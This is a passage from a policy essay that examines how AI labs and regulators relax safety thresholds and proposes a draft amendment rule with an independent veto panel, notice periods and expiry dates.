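The possible harms differ even more. The air-conditioner ruling came late but was still an effective remedy. A court that ruled two years after a laboratory weakened its security could not recover model weights stolen and copied in the meantime. The German defence exemption is the closest case on the other side of the argument, because its supporters feared that *refusing* to relax the limit could lead to irreversible harm. The risk of irreversible harm is a reason for caution both in relaxing a limit and in keeping one.

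### How far ten cases can be trusted

Ten cases are very few, and they are not independent. OpenAI added a competitor clause six months after Anthropic adopted a broader one, and two of the cases come from the same EU law.

Tsebelis's computer simulation illustrates how misleading such a small sample can be. With a hundred countries, the estimate almost exactly matched the true effect of the written rules, −0.6. With ten, the estimate was −1.55, more than two and a half times the true size, yet it still passed the usual test of statistical significance.

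Most of the cases here were included because someone relaxed a threshold, which also biases the evidence, and adding more cases of the same kind would not remove that bias. Suppose 100 boards with a strict amendment rule and 100 with a lax one each receive one proposal to relax a threshold. The strict boards approve 10 and the lax boards 60. A researcher who collects only approved relaxations finds 70, and the rule appears to have failed in all 10 from the strict boards. The strict boards' 90 refusals, which show the rule working, are recorded in minutes that the companies keep private. Some proposals never reach a vote because an executive expects the board to say no.

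A few refusals to relax a standard are on record. The air-conditioner ruling is one, and another may be that the Commission has so far not raised the 10^25 threshold, despite pressure from France and Germany. But companies leave fewer records than public bodies do, so there is least evidence about the laboratories.

Some of the relaxations were also corrections. The Commission had a fair case for postponing duties when the technical standards were missing, even if EU institutions were partly to blame for the delay. OpenAI had reason to stop judging safeguards by rerunning its capability tests. But a revision can improve a company's reasoning and still weaken its promises. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the 2025 version as clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, but says it "isn't much of a commitment".

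Tsebelis suggests comparing the text of an article before and after an unwritten change to see whether it became more or less restrictive. Zhu did much the same with the laboratories' written revisions. This comparison shows the direction of a change, but to judge whether the change was justified, a researcher would also need the evidence the company had at the time, which companies do not always publish.

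## A draft amendment rule for a laboratory and for a regulator

No laboratory or regulator has adopted the rule below. It draws on arrangements that held in one of the earlier cases and on gaps that allowed a threshold to be relaxed in another. Its numbers are judgement calls, so 45 or 90 days would serve much the same purpose as the 60 days it sets.

### The laboratory's rule

> **Scope.** A relaxation is any change that makes a threshold harder to reach or its consequences lighter. The change may be to the threshold, a definition, a test, a safeguard or the company's interpretation of any of these. A waiver for one model or customer counts as a relaxation, and so does a change if it is unclear whether it loosens or tightens oversight.

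A narrower scope would miss the easiest ways to relax a threshold. The US Energy Department kept its limit of 2.5 gallons a minute for showerheads but changed the definition of a showerhead. Google DeepMind dropped a figure from its AI research threshold and called the result "sharpened". The last sentence of the clause is based on Anthropic's May 2026 rewrite of its advanced weapons threshold, because it is unclear whether that rewrite made the threshold easier or harder to cross.

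Researchers replace tests all the time and can't convene a committee for each change. Staff could swap a test without one if they run the old and new versions on the same models and every model that failed the old version also fails the new one. The Clean Air Act has a similar rule for areas that missed an old ozone limit. The invented laboratory's new control group would not pass this check, because it cut the same model's ratio from 2.4 to 1.5, below the threshold of 2.

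For thresholds written in words, the company could keep a file of perhaps twenty past models and hypothetical results, and mark each as above or below the threshold on the day the board adopts it. A new wording that moves any of them from above to below is a relaxation.

> **Tightening.** The board may tighten a threshold by ordinary vote, with immediate effect. If it announces a trial period of up to one year when it does so, it may undo the tightening by ordinary vote before that period ends.

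The trial period is meant to avoid a problem with the appliance law, which never lets the Energy Department lower a standard and so gives it a reason to set weak ones. The company must set the trial's end date when it publishes the change and may not extend it. Otherwise it could keep a threshold provisional indefinitely, much as the department tried to do with air conditioners.

> **Relaxation.** A relaxation needs the votes of a majority of all directors, present or not, and the consent of an outside panel. Neither the panel's members nor the bodies that appoint them may have a financial interest in the company or its rivals. The company may not dismiss panel members or set their pay.

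The air-conditioner standard survived because a court outside the department could refuse the change. In Germany, the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats had to bargain with the Greens, whereas Hungary's two-thirds rule stopped nothing once one alliance had enough votes on its own. The draft includes the words "present or not" because in Hungary a boycott makes a cardinal law easier to pass.

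Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already has suitable wording on independence. Organisations that review the company's Risk Reports may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The same applies to the individual reviewers and anyone above them in their organisation, and these people may not be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone at Anthropic. The policy also warns against reviewers who depend entirely on work from AI companies. These reviewers only comment on reports, whereas the draft would give people who meet the same standard a veto over relaxations.

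The safest way to pay them is probably for the company to put several years' costs into a trust in advance. At $3 million a year, five years would cost $15 million, about what the invented laboratory loses in sales during two days of delay.

> **Evidence and notice.** At least 60 days before a relaxation takes effect, the company publishes the old and new wording, the total change since the original text, and what it has learned since it set the threshold. The panel sees any evidence too dangerous to publish.

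OpenAI's first framework required a summary of the evidence for and against each amendment, but the company dropped the requirement in 2025. Anthropic's 2024 decision on autonomous replication shows the problem with omitting such a summary, since the company reported that it had changed its mind but gave outsiders nothing to check.

The panel has the first 30 of the 60 days to publish a provisional view, the same time Anthropic gives its outside reviewers, and everyone else has the remaining 30 to respond. Publication alone stopped very little in the earlier cases, but under this rule a critic who finds a mistake can take it to someone with a veto.

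Anthropic already accepts a modest version of the evidence test for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. It says it will try to avoid making these goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". The draft applies that principle to thresholds and requires an outsider to judge whether the company follows it.

> **Models already under way.** A relaxation does not apply to a model whose training began before the company published the proposal, or to models built from it during the following year. If a threshold does not depend on a particular model, its relaxation takes effect after six months.

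The first sentence comes from the amendment that Anthropic made eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. A company can postpone a release, but it can't change the day a training run started, and on that day nobody has seen the model's test results.

The second sentence is needed because Anthropic's overall pace of progress can meet its AI research threshold even if no single model does. Anthropic redrafted this threshold on 8 July 2026. By early November, according to Zinner, it was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. With a six-month wait, the older wording would still have been in force then.

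> **Repeats and expiry.** The company may not resubmit a rejected relaxation, or one that is substantially the same, for a year. Every relaxation lapses after two years, and the earlier wording returns, unless the board and the panel renew it.

The draft bans quick repeats because, in the voting model from the section on Hungary and Germany, a proposal's chance of success rose from 0.42 with one attempt to 0.89 with four. The phrase "substantially the same" comes from the Congressional Review Act, which uses it to stop agencies from reissuing a cancelled rule.

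The expiry date is a lesson from the bank threshold. Congress raised that threshold in 2018, and it stayed there after Silicon Valley Bank failed because keeping it required no vote. With a two-year limit, Congress would have had to vote in 2020, 2022 and 2024 to keep the higher threshold. It might have renewed it each time, but the banks would have had to persuade Congress again in 2024, about a year after the failure, when people still remembered it.

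> **Emergencies.** The chief executive may suspend a threshold for up to 14 days, for one model and one named use, if keeping it would probably cause serious harm to people outside the company. The company must tell the panel within a day, and the panel may end the suspension. The company's deadlines, losses and competitive position are not grounds for suspension.

Suppose criminals are exploiting a flaw in hospital software, and an unreleased model above the hacking threshold can find the repair. The chief executive could let the hospitals' engineers use the model at once. The last sentence of the clause is based on the court's refusal to accept "an emergency of DOE's own making". The limit to one named use responds to the German amendment of 2025, which combined an urgent case for defence spending with a much less urgent one for railways and bridges.

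> **Protection of the rule.** The procedure for relaxations applies to any change to this rule or to the panel, and to withdrawing or replacing the framework.

Without this clause, the board could delete the panel by ordinary vote and then relax whatever it liked, as Hungary's parliament did with its four-fifths requirement. South Africa's constitution prevents this by also protecting the protective clause. But a company's policy is only a document on its website, so for the clause to be binding, the company would have to sign a contract with an outside foundation that could ask a court to block an unapproved change, or a legislature would have to require the procedure by law.

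### Why to measure from the original

A company will want an exemption for small changes, and a reasonable one saves everybody time. Suppose only changes above 25% need the panel's approval. If a company measures each change against the text just before it, it can raise a limit by 20% five times without asking:

$$1.2^5 \approx 2.49$$

The limit is now about two and a half times as high, and every step was within the rules. Cuts compound in the same way. Five cuts of 20% leave 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the original, so six weeks of safety testing shrink to two.

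If the company measures from the original threshold, the first step of 20% is still exempt. The second would bring the total increase to 44% (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44), so it needs approval. Smaller steps don't avoid the limit, because a company that moves by 1% at a time can take only 22 steps before the next one would pass 25%.

An exemption like this also needs a fixed unit. Suppose a company's safeguards stop 90% of attempts at misuse, and it proposes lowering that to 72%. That is a 20% cut in the share stopped, but the share that gets through rises from 10% to 28%, so nearly three times as many attempts succeed. The company should have to choose the unit when it sets the threshold, and the unit should measure harm or danger wherever possible.

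For computing thresholds, the baseline has to be the capability that the threshold originally covered, because the original figure isn't good enough either. If training methods become six times as efficient in a year and a regulator also raises its limit 2.49-fold, a developer can stay below the limit with about 15 times as much effective compute as before.

The draft rule allows the panel to replace the baseline if it finds that the original was wrong from the start and publishes its reasons. Approving a relaxation does not by itself reset the baseline, because each approved change would then make room for another exempt one.

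### The regulator's rule

A regulator does not sell the product and is already bound by a law it cannot rewrite. It is more likely to be slow, or to listen too closely to the companies it supervises.

| Subject | Procedure | Case behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Tightening | In force 30 days after publication; lapses after a year unless the regulator confirms it following a consultation | The appliance law, which keeps a mistaken standard in place |
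| Relaxation | Six months' notice, a finding that overall protection does not fall, and the consent of an independent scientific panel | The EU's conditions for removing high-risk uses; the Fed's 2019 rule, which needed only three votes |
| Review | Every six months, with an estimate of the least capable model that the threshold would now miss | California's 10^26 threshold, which has drifted |
| Missed review | After 90 days, the scientific panel's recommended figure takes effect if it is stricter | The air-conditioner standard that came seven years late |
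| Lawsuits | State attorneys general and registered non-profit groups may sue before anyone is hurt; a court may suspend the change | The 2004 air-conditioner ruling; the bank rule that outsiders could hardly challenge |

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the computing needed to get the same result falls by a factor of about 2.4 (√6) between six-monthly reviews of a computing threshold, and by a factor of six between annual reviews. Estimates of efficiency are uncertain, so the regulator would need to give a range and a reason for the figure it picks.

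The appliance law gives challengers 60 days to go to court, but many mistakes take longer to become apparent. The draft would therefore let the same groups, and the companies, petition the regulator at any time with new evidence. A company subject to a threshold that covers harmless models would then have a remedy that air-conditioner manufacturers lacked.

Where a federal regulator and the states both set thresholds, the federal one should be a minimum. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues this in a passage Mowshowitz quotes with approval. He adds that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its negligence. If courts agreed, a company that relaxed its own threshold shortly before an accident might have to explain the timing to a jury.

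None of this would bind the legislature that wrote it. A constitutional provision could bind it, but hardly anyone would want to put a training compute figure in a constitution.

### A treaty that separates definitions from amendments

Another way to combine protection with flexibility is to divide a text by subject. The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Article XIV of the treaty sets out how the parties could revise it.

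The technical staff of a new international agency could change specific definitions and methods of implementation if a majority of its Executive Council approved. The examples given cover seven of the treaty's articles. A fundamental change to an article's purpose, or any change to the voting procedures, would require an amendment. At least a third of the member states would have to support considering it, and none could vote against it. If the Council recommended an amendment, it would pass unless a state rejected it within 90 days. The parties would also meet every three years to review how the treaty was working.

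The design suits AI thresholds in two ways. It lets technical terms keep up with the technology, and it protects the amendment rule itself, so a simple majority can't begin by rewriting the voting procedures. Many environmental treaties make a similar division by putting their technical lists in annexes that are easier to change.

But a majority of the Council could also use the easy route to weaken the treaty, by redefining which training runs count. Somebody would also have to decide when a new definition amounts to a new purpose, and the article does not name anyone. The draft rule above instead separates changes that weaken oversight from changes that strengthen it. Some changes will be hard to classify under that rule too, so it assigns doubtful cases to the stricter procedure.

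Unanimity is also very demanding. If each of 40 states independently had a 98% chance of accepting a sensible amendment, all of them would accept it only about 45% of the time. A rule this strict may suit a ban whose supporters fear any weakening, but it would suit a company badly because the original thresholds were guesses.

If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* calls the text an illustrative example by people who are not policymakers, so it would be unfair to treat every gap as deliberate. The two approaches could also be combined, so that the Council could tighten a definition by majority but would need a larger vote and outside scientific advice to loosen one.

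### Two real amendments under the draft

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded more kinds of insider from the attackers its security had to stop. Under the draft rule, this would count as a relaxation because it weakened a required safeguard, even though Anthropic called the change minor. If Anthropic had published the proposal that day, the change could have taken effect on 13 July at the earliest. The old standard would still have applied to Claude Opus 4, because its training had begun long before then.

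For later models, the panel would have had to weigh the company's arguments about jailbreaks and sabotage, neither of which depended on anything new. It might still have accepted them, since a threshold can be wrong from the start. Or it might have approved a narrower exclusion, under which the company would not have to protect against dishonest employees but would still have to protect against outsiders who hijack an honest employee's account. The risk from such outsiders was part of Ryan Greenblatt's objection.

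The draft could also have made things worse. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 only as a precaution. If those protections had included a security standard the company could not meet, it would have had a strong reason to decide that the model was below the threshold. Opus 4 might then have been released with weaker protections than it had.

OpenAI's competitor clause of April 2025 is a waiver written in advance. Under the draft rule, OpenAI would have needed the panel's consent to adopt the clause and again each time it used it. The conditions OpenAI attached to the clause are sensible, and the draft could keep them all and change only who decides whether the company has met them. The clause would also have lapsed in June 2027 unless the company and the panel renewed it.

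A rival's reckless release would not count as an emergency by itself. OpenAI would have to keep its safeguards for at least 60 days while the panel looked at the evidence, and some customers might leave. The weaker safeguards would then apply only to models whose training began after the proposal, so the clause would be almost useless for responding to a competitor's latest release. These restrictions would be a heavy burden if the rival's release did make OpenAI's safeguards pointless, but a fair one if the company mainly wanted its customers back.

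Anthropic's current policy also includes a clause for strengthening protections. If a competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying a model. Under the draft, the board could adopt such improvements by ordinary vote on the same day.

### Would a company abandon or evade the rule?

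Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions that were harder to amend tended not to last as long, and a company can replace its policy far more easily than a country can replace its constitution. According to GovAI, Anthropic could have done one of three things in February 2026: keep its pause commitment and honour it, keep it and use the exception for careless rivals, or drop it and explain why. GovAI prefers the last, partly because using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its own models added little risk. On this view, a stricter amendment rule would mainly have penalised Anthropic for being candid.

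The draft adds a fourth choice, asking the panel for a shorter or conditional pause. If the argument about careless rivals is as good as GovAI thinks, a company should be able to make it to people who don't own its shares. But if the panel refused, Anthropic might have withdrawn the whole policy. A voluntary rule cannot prevent that. It can only make the withdrawal an open breach instead of an authorised board decision, as it is under the present rule.

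Evasion is harder to address because an amendment rule protects only a threshold's text, which a company determined to avoid a halt may not need to change. The more difficult it is to relax a threshold, the more a company gains by writing a vague one or by deciding that a model has not crossed it. The file of reference cases helps with thresholds that already have a settled meaning, but not with those the company has not written yet, and the panel has no power over the evaluators who judge a new model.

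### Should today's board bind a better-informed one?

A board in 2028 will know things that the board of 2026 could only guess at. It seems odd to let the guess win.

The later board can act on most of what it learns. It can tighten a threshold the same day it discovers a new danger, and if it finds that a threshold is pointless, it can show the panel its evidence, including evidence too sensitive to publish. It also has more at stake, because by then it may have a finished model and impatient investors. The draft therefore delays any decision to relax a threshold and has someone without those interests check it. A company that spots a pointless threshold before it starts training its next model loses very little time.

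An experienced researcher, though, may see that a test has become meaningless months before being able to prove it. Because the panel will know less about the newest models than the staff do, it will sometimes reject a good proposal. The draft allows these mistakes because approving a bad proposal could be irreversible. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely will reasonably consider this a bad tradeoff.

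### A company bound alone

Anthropic itself relied on the competition objection when it rewrote its policy. Amodei's recent choices give a rough idea of how much delay one company will accept by itself. Anthropic is adopting an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. For a law that covers everyone, Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The delay Anthropic accepts alone is therefore roughly a sixth to a quarter of the one Amodei proposes for all companies.

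The draft rule places no burden on a laboratory that keeps its thresholds, but it can seriously delay one that wants to relax them. Suppose a laboratory is 90 days ahead of its nearest rival and finds, after training a model, that it needs 60 more days to meet a safeguard that the panel agrees was a mistake. It still has to meet the safeguard for that model, so its lead shrinks to 30 days. A laboratory with a lead of less than 60 days would fall behind.

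The draft still allows arguments about rivals, but it keeps the strong safeguards in place until the company proves its case for lowering them. GovAI points out that Anthropic's old policy started from strong safeguards and allowed exceptions, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards.

Companies could also adopt the rule together. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves". A later version could include a common amendment rule and a shared panel, so that each company knew the others could not quietly relax their thresholds. Competition lawyers would want to review any agreement that delays products.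 A signatory could also still leave the accord.

That would not bind a developer outside the agreement. If one such developer is careless and close behind, a company that follows the draft may lose its lead without making anyone safer. No amendment rule for a single company solves this.

### Capture of the outside panel

Formal independence from the regional banks did not stop Congress and the president from raising the threshold in 2018. An AI panel would face more personal pressure, because few people understand frontier models well enough to judge a safety test, and many of them have worked for a laboratory or hope to. Anthropic writes that no well-established organisations exist even to review its Risk Reports.

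It would help to have different institutions appoint the members, such as a national academy, a consumer organisation and a court. Members could also serve one fixed term, publish their votes and reasons, and agree not to work for any AI developer for two years afterwards. But this ban would put off some of the best candidates, particularly younger researchers, who can't easily give up two years of the most interesting jobs in their field.

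Ganghof and Eppner's findings on upper houses suggest that a panel that resists capture may not last. A company would have a reason to get rid of a strict panel, and members who understood this might approve doubtful proposals so that they could still veto a worse proposal later.

Outsiders could not easily tell whether a panel had been captured. If it approved twenty relaxations in a row, it might have been, or the company might have learned to submit only proposals with good evidence. Published reasons would help a careful reader distinguish the two, but some of the evidence would be secret, and laboratories would often want to hire the people best able to assess the rest.
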